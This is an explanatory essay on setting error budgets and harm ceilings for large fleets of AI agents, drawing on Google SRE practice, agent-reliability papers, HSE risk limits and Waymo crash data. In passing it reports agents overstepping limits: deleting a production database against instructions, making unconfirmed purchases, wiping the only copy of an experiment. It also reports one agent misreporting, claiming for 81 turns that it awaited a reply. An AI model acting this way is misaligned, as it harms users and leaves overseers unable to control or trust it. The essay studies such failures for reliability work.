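# Setting error budgets for AI agents that take millions of actions

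## Error budgets and what changes at high volume

An error budget is the amount of failure that an organisation agrees in advance to accept from a system over a stated period. Engineers at Google devised the method for websites and other online services, where a failure usually means a page that does not load. Researchers have since begun to apply it to AI agents, which now act at volumes that only large websites used to reach. Even an agent that fails only once in a million actions fails ten times a day if it takes ten million actions a day. The operator has to decide how many failures of each kind to tolerate, and then show that the agents stay within those limits.

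### Agents and actions

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a customer database, a payment system or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies individual tool calls because a company that supplies a model can see the calls but often cannot see how its customers combine them. An action is one tool call that reads or changes something outside the model, such as looking up an order or refunding it. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, are irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo their effects.

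AI agents already take millions of actions a day. Salesforce, which sells agents for sales and customer service, counts "agentic work units", each roughly one record updated, workflow triggered, decision made or outside tool called. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported 771 million of these units in one quarter, or about 8.4 million a day. A unit is not quite the same as a tool call, and Salesforce's chief executive told investors that the company was still working out what the numbers meant.

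### How the budget works

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's name for having software engineers, rather than a separate staff of administrators, run its services. Its practitioners start from a service level indicator (SLI), which is normally the number of good events divided by the number of all events, for instance the share of requests that got a successful response. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that share over a stated period, such as 99.9% in 30 days. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

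error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events

Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes a service with a 99.9% objective and 3 million requests in four weeks. Its error budget is 3,000 failed requests, so one outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

Measured in time, the same 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage out of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, or 8.76 hours in a full year according to Google's *Availability Table*. Google mostly counts requests instead, because its services run in many places and are nearly always at least partly up. If traffic is steady, a fault that affects a tenth of requests for 432 minutes uses as much of the budget as a total outage of 43.2 minutes. Counting events also suits agents better, since a fleet of them is rarely all up or all down.

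Google's *Introduction*, by the founder of its SRE group, calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Users can't tell 99.999% reliability from 100%, because their laptops, home networks and internet providers fail often enough to hide the difference. Each further step in reliability may also cost a hundred times as much as the one before. And a service that must never fail can never be changed, because changes to running systems cause roughly 70% of outages.

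The target is therefore a business decision. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could raise its target from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the extra 0.09% of successful requests is worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than $900.

Google also meant the budget to end a conflict between developers and operations staff. Managers judged developers on how fast they released new features and operations staff on how rarely the service broke, so developers pushed for releases and operations staff invented reasons to delay them. Under a shared budget, product managers set the objective and a monitoring system measures performance against it. Releases continue until the budget runs out. Developers who skimp on testing therefore risk blocking their own future releases, and they tend to become more careful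 as the budget shrinks.

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, wrote out what such a bargain looks like for an imaginary game service. If the service has overspent its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget obliges the team to hold a formal review. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the sums. None of this works unless someone really has the authority to stop a launch, and Google admits that a product team may not accept a freeze unless management imposes it. (Teams also set alerts on the burn rate, the speed at which they are using the budget.)

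### Percentages, counts and volume

Two formulas carry most of the arithmetic. If a fleet takes *N* actions and each has probability *p* of failing, then

expected failures = *N* × *p*

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − exp(−*Np*)

The approximation is very close when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number of failures over 100,000 actions is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Over a million actions, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%. Over ten million, the expected number is 10, and the chance of having no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

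The formula for the expected number of failures holds even when failures are correlated. The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, and they may well not be when agents share a model and instructions. If one fault makes many agents fail together, the long-run average can stay the same while more days have no failures and some have very many.

If the budget is a percentage, the number of permitted failures grows in proportion to *N*, but if it is a fixed count, the permitted failure rate has to fall as volume rises. The table compares a 99.9% objective with a fixed allowance of 100 failures a day, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

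| Actions per day | Failures allowed per day at 99.9% | Failure rate needed to stay at 100 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The two budgets are identical at 100,000 actions a day but differ by a factor of a thousand at 100 million, even though neither target has changed.

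A percentage is the natural measure for someone visiting a website, because her chance of meeting an error does not depend on how many other people are visiting. An agent's customer can reason in the same way. But the people who repair the damage, pay for it or answer for it to a regulator face the total number of errors, which can grow under a percentage budget without anyone having agreed to it. Salesforce's figures show how quickly that could happen. The company's running total had risen from 2.4 billion work units to 3.8 billion by the following quarter's results, according to CXM's *Salesforce's AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*. That implies about 1.4 billion units in roughly three months, against 771 million in the quarter before. Under any fixed percentage budget on those units, the number of errors allowed per quarter would have nearly doubled.

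Proposals for agents have so far tended to keep the percentage form. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) defines a fleet's budget as (1 − SLO) multiplied by the number of decisions, so the budget grows with every decision the fleet makes. Besides ordinary technical failures, it counts invented actions, policy breaches, agents exceeding their permitted scope and cost overruns against the budget.

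*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets error budgets in weighted failures per 1,000 requests, counting a critical failure as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. The budget for customer-facing systems is 5. At 10 million requests a day, that allows 50,000 weighted failures, enough for more than 16,000 critical ones daily, though the same rate looks strict for a small chatbot.

At high volume, even an extremely small error rate produces events that somebody has to deal with. Bacon, of Google, writes that the company's Spanner database handles well over a billion queries a second, and that its safeguards detect or prevent silent data corruption from faulty hardware several times a week. Spanner handles more than 600 trillion queries a week at that speed, so the rate of corruption is close to zero, but Google still does specific engineering work to catch it and to remove the machines responsible.

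### An invented fleet

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that look after customer accounts by answering questions, correcting records, issuing refunds and sending emails. Each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, so together they take 10 million a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If 0.8% of these actions are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's study of real tool calls, the agents take 80,000 irreversible actions a day.

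If the company adopts a 99.9% objective, the fleet may fail 10,000 times a day, or once per agent, which adds up to 3.65 million failures a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, which the success rate doesn't measure. Ten thousand database look-ups that time out and succeed on a second try are a nuisance at most, while 10,000 refunds paid into strangers' accounts would be a scandal.

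The target also doesn't limit how many of the failures can be irreversible actions. If failures were spread evenly over all actions, the invented fleet would get 80 irreversible actions wrong a day. But it would still meet the target if all 10,000 failures were among its 80,000 irreversible actions, which would mean one in eight of those went wrong.

Google's *Embracing Risk* treats some errors as more serious than others. It compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else, and for the second fault it recommends taking the whole service offline while engineers investigate. Google also suggests setting separate objectives for different kinds of request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) goes further by averaging agents' scores for consistency, robustness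 and predictability but keeping safety violations out of the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise get a respectable score.

### Cheap, visible and recoverable failures

A single percentage worked well for Google because its failures were mostly minor, visible and recoverable. All three assumptions are less reliable for agents.

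The assumption Google states most openly is that a single failure does little damage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, which draws on engineers who had worked in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medical devices, concludes that Google can use error budgets to innovate quickly because most of its products don't directly put lives at risk. The $900 calculation similarly assumes that a failed request costs only the revenue from that request. An agent's action can cost far more than it would have earned. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Automated systems can also repeat an expensive error very fast. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a few hours because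 of a software fault that involved no language model.

Failures that produce an error page are easy to see, but an agent can fail without producing any error. Google's *Example SLO Document* counts only responses with a 5XX status as failures, the codes a web server returns when it fails to handle a request, and treats everything else as a success. By that rule, an agent that emails the wrong customer has succeeded, because the mail server accepted the message.

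*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, where every automated check reported that the system was healthy. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were discovered by a person looking at the output. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The study covers a single system with one operator and includes only silent failures, so it can't be used to estimate what share of agent failures are silent. It does show that a monitoring dashboard can miss such failures for weeks. Google partly addresses this problem in its own services by feeding in test cases with known answers and counting the wrong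 results, but this catches only mistakes somebody thought to test for.

Even at Google, percentages mislead when they ignore whether damage can be repaired. An objective of 99.99% is demanding for uptime, but as Google's *Data Integrity* points out, the same figure applied to the bytes of a 2-gigabyte file permits 200 kilobytes of garbage, enough to ruin most documents and databases. It matters far more whether engineers can restore the file, and how soon, because a file they can't restore is lost for good. If they restore it within half an hour, it has still been available 99.99% of the year. In a review of 19 data recovery efforts at Google, the hardest cases were slow corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the bug that caused it was released.

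The original budget's remedy, freezing releases, is also less effective for agents. It helps a website because changes cause most of its outages, but a fleet of agents with a steady failure rate keeps failing at that rate during a freeze. Rolling back a bad release prevents more wrong emails but doesn't recall those already sent. If a fault in the hypothetical fleet stayed hidden for 60 days, as the longest of Wu's incidents did, the agents would take 4.8 million irreversible actions before anyone noticed.

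## Choosing what counts as a failure and how severe it is

An operator can count failures per action, per task, per session or per affected person, and the same agents can look safe by one of these measures and unsafe by another.

Suppose that each task in the invented fleet, such as handling one customer's request, takes 20 actions, and that each customer brings the company 12 tasks a year. Suppose also that the fleet only just meets a 99.9% objective for actions, that failures are independent, and that one failed action spoils the whole task. The table shows the result, and all its figures are invented.

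| Unit | Number | Share with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 million a day | 0.1% |
| Task of 20 actions | 500,000 a day | 2.0% |
| Customer with 12 tasks | 15.2 million a year | 21% over the year |

The task figure comes from the formula for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is now the number of actions in a task. If *p* is one in 1,000 and *n* is 20, 1.98% of tasks fail, or about 9,900 a day. When failure rates are small, the rate allowed per action is roughly the rate allowed per task divided by *n*. A company that wants 99.9% of its 20-action tasks to succeed can therefore allow no more than about one failure in 20,000 actions.

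### What each unit misses

Counting failures per action can make an agent look reliable even when it makes no progress on its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The failure rate was therefore about 2% per action, although the task failed completely, and a longer wait would have lowered the rate further.

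Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80, which quadruples the denominator of a per-action failure rate. An operator can avoid rewarding the extra operations by dividing failures by tasks instead, or by counting only the actions that change something.

Task counts have the opposite weakness, since an agent can do serious damage on the way to a correct result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on benchmarks in software engineering, computer use and science. Its safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one run that passed, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find.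 This erased the only copy of a long-running experiment and lost weeks of computation.

It isn't always obvious whether a task has failed, either. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of requests to simulated web services. In 169 of 219 failed runs on the longest sequences, the agent had left the service in the correct state and only its final answer was wrong or incomplete. An agent could likewise refund the right amount but tell the customer a different figure, so the operator's definition of success has to cover both what the agent does and what it reports.

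A session is one continuous conversation or stretch of work, and it may contain several tasks. It is a useful unit for errors that carry over from one task to the next. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at the start of a session may get every later task wrong too, and those failures share one cause. Counting affected people matters most when a single action reaches many of them. A faulty email to 50,000 customers is one failed action, but it should not be treated as equal to one misdirected email.

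The operator also has to decide which components' failures to count. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the controlling agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Customers have no reason to care which component produced such an answer, so the budget should cover the whole deployed system, including the software around the model.

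### How errors combine over a task

The formula for task failure makes three assumptions that don't hold for real agents: every step is equally risky, steps fail independently, and any failed step ruins the task. Under those assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

Wan and colleagues tested the formula by measuring how often each model completed each subtask on its own, multiplying the success rates together, and comparing the product with how often the model completed the whole sequence. For two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For 20 subtasks, the prediction was 41% and the models achieved 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the last subtask of a long sequence and any earlier steps that later ones depended on, so an agent could get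 some of the other steps wrong without penalty. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a simulated service well tends to handle the later part well too. They did not measure how much each explanation contributes.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that made a mistake still went on to solve the task in 72% of software engineering runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a programming agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked. An agent that looks after customer accounts probably gets such feedback on only some of its mistakes. A database will reject a badly formed request, but it will accept a refund of the wrong amount. No later step can undo an irreversible action, so the operator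 should assume that failures in such actions will never be corrected.

Mistakes also cluster. In the software engineering runs, human annotators marked a step as wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the chance of error depends only on the previous step, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. Independent errors at that rate would put at least one mistake in 75% of runs of 28 steps, the average length on that benchmark. With clustering, about 58% of runs would contain a mistake, but those runs would contain more mistakes on average.

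*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with reliability falling faster than independent errors would predict as tasks get longer. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors, but correlation can't be the whole explanation. If the average error rate per step stays the same, clustering the errors leaves more runs with none. Reliability could still fall faster if each step became riskier as the run went on, but that is a separate problem from correlation.

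Some researchers measure tasks by time instead of steps. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Under this model, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long. Extrapolated far beyond the data, the formula implies that an agent with a half-life of five hours would achieve 99.9% success only on tasks that take a human 26 seconds or less.

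Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparisons across tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. If the risk does decline, more failures would come early for a given half-life. Short tasks would then fail more often than a constant rate implies, and very high reliability would be harder to achieve.

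*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The operator can still put limits on the share of tasks with at least one failed action without knowing how errors depend on each other. If every task has *n* actions and *p* is the average failure rate per action, that share must lie between *p* and *np*. For the invented fleet, that is between 0.1% and 2%, or 500 to 10,000 tasks a day. The low figure would require all 20 actions to fail in each affected task. Because the range is so wide, the company should measure its task failures directly.

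When an agent serves repeat customers, it also matters how consistently it completes the same task. Wan and colleagues gave every model five attempts at each of 467 tasks. Each model completed 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models. A test that lets the agent retry until it succeeds would hide most of that difference. In a live deployment, a failed attempt may also change somebody's account before the agent tries again.

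### Sorting failures by their consequences

Four properties decide how much a failure matters: its severity, whether anyone can undo it, how easily someone will notice it, and how many people it affects. Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness*, the paper whose weighted budget appeared earlier, uses a similar list. It grades severity from low to critical and reach from a single request to the general public. It calls detection immediate if an alert goes off within minutes, delayed if discovery takes hours or days, and silent if only an audit, a complaint or a manual review reveals the failure.

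Severity depends on both the type of action and its context. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model score errors from 0 to 10 in their study of agent reliability. They told the model to score recoverable wrong outputs near the bottom, exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, and destructive operations or lost data at 8.5 or above. The same command scores lower if it deletes a test table than if it deletes a live one.

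A failure that is easy to repair on the day it happens can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Staff can restore a deleted record only while a backup exists, and a bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment only until the recipient withdraws the money. Many failures are hard to notice. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct. A scan for suspicious text patterns also missed 77% of the unsafe actions that their audit found. A failure that staff would discover too late to undo should not be classed as mild just because it could be undone in theory.

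Some rule breaches do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. The customer loses nothing, but an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. It is sensible to count this separately as a near miss, since recording it as a leak of private data or leaving it out would be misleading.

### How many actions are irreversible?

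The best public evidence on what agents do comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to build their own software on its models. Its model Claude read each call in context and labelled it. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which is the figure used for the invented fleet.

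These figures are reassuring about ordinary use, but they are a weak basis for a safety budget. Claude made the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could and found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the figures for human oversight are upper limits. Humans were also involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls for highly complex goals compared with 87% for minimally complex ones.

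Studying calls one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. Looking up a customer's record and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing that record to someone else is not. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests.

The sample covers one provider between late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long jobs such as repeated file edits. The share of irreversible actions could be very different in a customer service fleet, so a real company should measure its own. If customer service agents ended every 20-action task with an email to the customer, at least 5% of their actions would be irreversible, about six times Anthropic's 0.8%. The invented fleet keeps the 0.8% figure, which allows at most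 one irreversible action in about every six tasks.

The share of actions that are irreversible can also differ from the share of failures that are. Three quarters of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit were irreversible, although the audit looked for dangerous behaviour and so isn't comparable with a random sample. An operator who assumes that failures are spread evenly across all actions could badly underestimate how many of them are irreversible.

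### One weighted total or a budget for each class

An operator who has sorted failures by severity can combine them into a weighted total or give each class its own budget. A weighted total is simpler to report, but it allows more failures of one kind if there are fewer of another.

Bajaj's scheme in *Evaluation Blindness* is a clear example of weighting. Between the 3 points for a critical failure and the 0.5 for a low-severity one, a high-severity failure counts as 2 and a medium one as 1. Customer-facing systems get a budget of 5 per 1,000 requests, but critical decisions such as credit and medical triage get only 1, while internal tools get 20 and experiments 100. The share of the budget used is

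utilisation = weighted failures ÷ (requests ÷ 1,000) ÷ budget × 100%

Bajaj's category for the most consequential decisions has the strictest budget. At 100,000 credit requests a month, that budget permits a weighted total of 100, which is enough for 33 critical failures.

An arithmetic error in Bajaj's worked example hides how lenient this is. In the example, a credit system handles 100,000 requests with one critical failure and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. The paper reports a utilisation of 50% and a status of "WARNING". Its formula actually gives 5%, which counts as "HEALTHY", and even 50% would only be "ELEVATED" under its thresholds. Bajaj presents the warning as evidence that the weights make the system respond to serious failures, but with the arithmetic corrected, a critical failure in a lending decision has little effect on the result.

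Larger weights would help, but teams could still offset critical failures by reducing minor ones. Under the existing weights, one critical failure counts as much as six low-severity ones, so a team that eliminated 60 low-severity failures a month would gain room for ten more critical failures. The budget also depends on what counts as a request. For the invented fleet, the customer-facing budget allows a weighted total of 50,000 a day if each action counts as a request, but 2,500 if each task does.

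The best argument for keeping severe failures separate is Rabanser and colleagues' reason for leaving safety out of their average score. They also treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere can't make up for it.

Their study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately made tools fail. They mainly found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models had become much more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund,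 a mistake the invented fleet could also make.

The study is a limited guide to severe failures. A language model judged the violations, and each model had only 130 runs under normal conditions (26 customer service tasks with five attempts each), so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not appear.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately from other qualities, but they combine violations of different severity into one score and don't propose a budget for each class. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Only a separate limit for each class stops minor and severe violations from being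 traded against each other.

Separate limits have drawbacks. Staff have a reason to put a borderline failure in the milder class, especially when the severe class's budget is nearly used up. The rarest class also produces so few events that its rate is hard to estimate. And a fixed limit can block a worthwhile trade-off. For example, an extra check might prevent one serious privacy breach a year but cause thousands of short delays. A company that had already used up its budget for delays would have to reject the check or openly revise the limit. This last drawback seems acceptable, because it means a manager has to approve the trade-off, rather than a formula making it without anyone noticing.

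The first problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort mistakes, the models agreed reasonably well on ten broad families (a score of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on 88 detailed categories (0.30). Those categories describe types of mistake, not severity, but the same pattern probably holds for severity. A few classes with clear boundaries will give more reliable counts than a detailed scale. Aviation, which has far more experience classifying failures, also uses a handful of severity classes.

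Weighting is still defensible when the harms are interchangeable. If every failure costs a known amount of money, no single failure is ruinous, and the company can fully compensate whoever loses out, weights proportional to cost give the expected loss, which is sensible to limit. Rabanser and colleagues' score is also based on the classic definition of risk as probability multiplied by severity. A company could reasonably use weights within a class of failures, for instance to count a $40 billing error as twice a $20 one. Weighting is unsuitable when the total includes harms that money can't repair, or when the weights are round numbers that nobody has compared with actual costs. Neither paper compares weighted and separate budgets in a live deployment, so the case for separate budgets rests on this reasoning rather than on a measured reduction in harm.

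### Four classes for the invented fleet

The invented company gives each of four classes of failure its own budget and doesn't let budget move between classes. It classifies each failure by the harm that remains after any repair, and an incident that fits several classes counts only in the most severe. If one action harms several people, it counts once for each person. Actions that a safeguard blocks in time don't count as failures, though the company records them as near misses. The $1,000 boundary and the rest of the table are also invented.

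| Class | What belongs in it | Example | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The system corrects the fault itself, and the customer notices a short delay at most | A look-up times out and succeeds on the second try | Failed actions |
| Repairable error | A task ends wrongly, but staff can put everything right at reasonable cost | An agent saves the wrong postal address, and staff correct it before anyone uses it | Failed tasks, once per affected customer |
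| Limited lasting harm | Nobody can undo the effect, but any loss is below $1,000 per person and no private data reaches a stranger | An agent pays a $40 refund into a stranger's account, and the company can't recover it | People or accounts harmed |
| Serious irreversible harm | Someone suffers a permanent loss of $1,000 or more, private data reaches a stranger, or the only copy of an important record disappears | An agent emails one customer's financial history to another | People harmed |

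## Deciding how much total harm to tolerate

The invented company needs a harm ceiling for its most severe class, serious irreversible harm. The ceiling is the largest number of such harms it will tolerate across the whole fleet in a year. Suppose it chooses 10 people harmed.

An operator has to choose how much total harm to tolerate, because no formula produces a number such as 10. The operator can borrow limits from other dangerous activities, compare the agents with the people they replace, weigh expected costs against benefits, or accept whatever a law, contract or insurer requires. For the invented fleet, these methods give ceilings ranging from about ten harms a year to more than 4,000, so the choice of method matters far more than the precision of any one calculation.

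### Limits from dangerous industries

The best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE inspectors still evaluate risks in the way described in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides them into three regions. HSE rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and regards those in the bottom as insignificant. People tolerate the risks in between for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

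| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for the public above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both below | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A company using the scheme estimates the yearly risk to an exposed person and sees which region it falls in. If the risk is in the middle region, the company lists the further safeguards it could add and must adopt each one unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

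In practice, the upper limits rarely matter, and the duty to keep reducing risk has much more effect. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 388,565 in services, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Google's error budget doesn't impose that duty, and teams may spend the budget on faster releases. Under ALARP, if the hypothetical fleet has harmed four people by June, the company can't treat the remaining six harms as permitted. It must still adopt any reasonable safeguard that would prevent them.

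A ceiling of 10 harms a year is strict by HSE's standards. With 15.2 million customers, it gives the average customer an annual risk of about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE's figures apply only to death, which is much worse than a lost $1,000 or a leaked bank statement. Even if the company treated its serious harms as strictly as deaths, HSE's broadly acceptable level would allow 15 a year, and its limit for the public would allow 1,520.

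But the test has the same weakness as a percentage budget. If the company doubled its customers, it could harm twice as many people without raising anyone's risk. HSE recognises that the total can be unacceptable even when the average person's risk is low. In the late 1990s, accidents with domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, almost the same rate as the invented fleet's ceiling. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were putting tenants at risk to save money on simple safety checks.

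### Risk to one person and risk to society

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a year. Regulators use "societal risk" to mean the chance that a single event harms many people. They usually show it as an F–N curve, which plots, for each number of deaths *N*, the yearly frequency *F*(*N*) of events that kill at least *N* people. The curve never rises as *N* increases, because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. Adding up *F*(*N*) for every whole number from 1 upwards gives the expected number of deaths a year.

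The same curve can describe people harmed in other ways, and it can distinguish fleets that have the same yearly average. Suppose one version of the invented fleet harms ten people a year in ten separate incidents. Another harms nobody in a normal year but has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of sending private data about 50,000 customers to strangers. Both average 10 harms a year. On the curve, the first fleet has ten incidents a year at *N* = 1 and none at *N* = 2, while the second has a flat line at 0.0002 all the way to 50,000. The second fleet would almost certainly stay within its ceiling in any given year, but a leak would exceed that ceiling 5,000-fold.

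HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from the case of a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger they posed, and ministers decided that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

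Some regulators set stricter limits on larger accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits across several industries and gives the Dutch nuclear rule as an example. The rule allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with 10 deaths, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one with 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

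The obvious objection to all these limits is that they are partly accidents of history. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain about how companies use such targets. HSE calls its own figures guidelines and doesn't want them treated as rigid. In an earlier document on nuclear power, HSE noted that some industries' risks are arguably easier to accept than others'.

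Even a somewhat arbitrary limit is useful if the company sets it in advance because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is. Operators of AI agents have good reason to copy the structure of HSE's scheme, with its upper limit, duty to keep improving and separate limit on mass incidents, but much less reason to copy the numbers.

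### Doing no worse than people

A machine that takes over human work could instead be required to match the people who did it before. The best-measured example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes their crash rate, regardless of fault, alongside the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

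| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, roughly 85% to 99% if we treat the human rate as exact. For injuries of any kind, with about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024, the interval is 79% to 85%. Even the low ends of these ranges are large improvements. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough to compare deaths alone.

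An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached similar conclusions. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Driverless car companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers used each crash's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% less common. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

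Comparing harm from machines with harm from people is misleading if the two rates count different things. According to Waymo, crashes in American police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average. The country has 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are. An operator of agents could make the same mistake by counting an incident once for each agent involved, but only once in total when several employees contributed to it.

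People disagree more about which humans to use as the standard. Waymo's benchmark includes everyone who drives in the area, even drunk and exhausted drivers, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the human standard is too low. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

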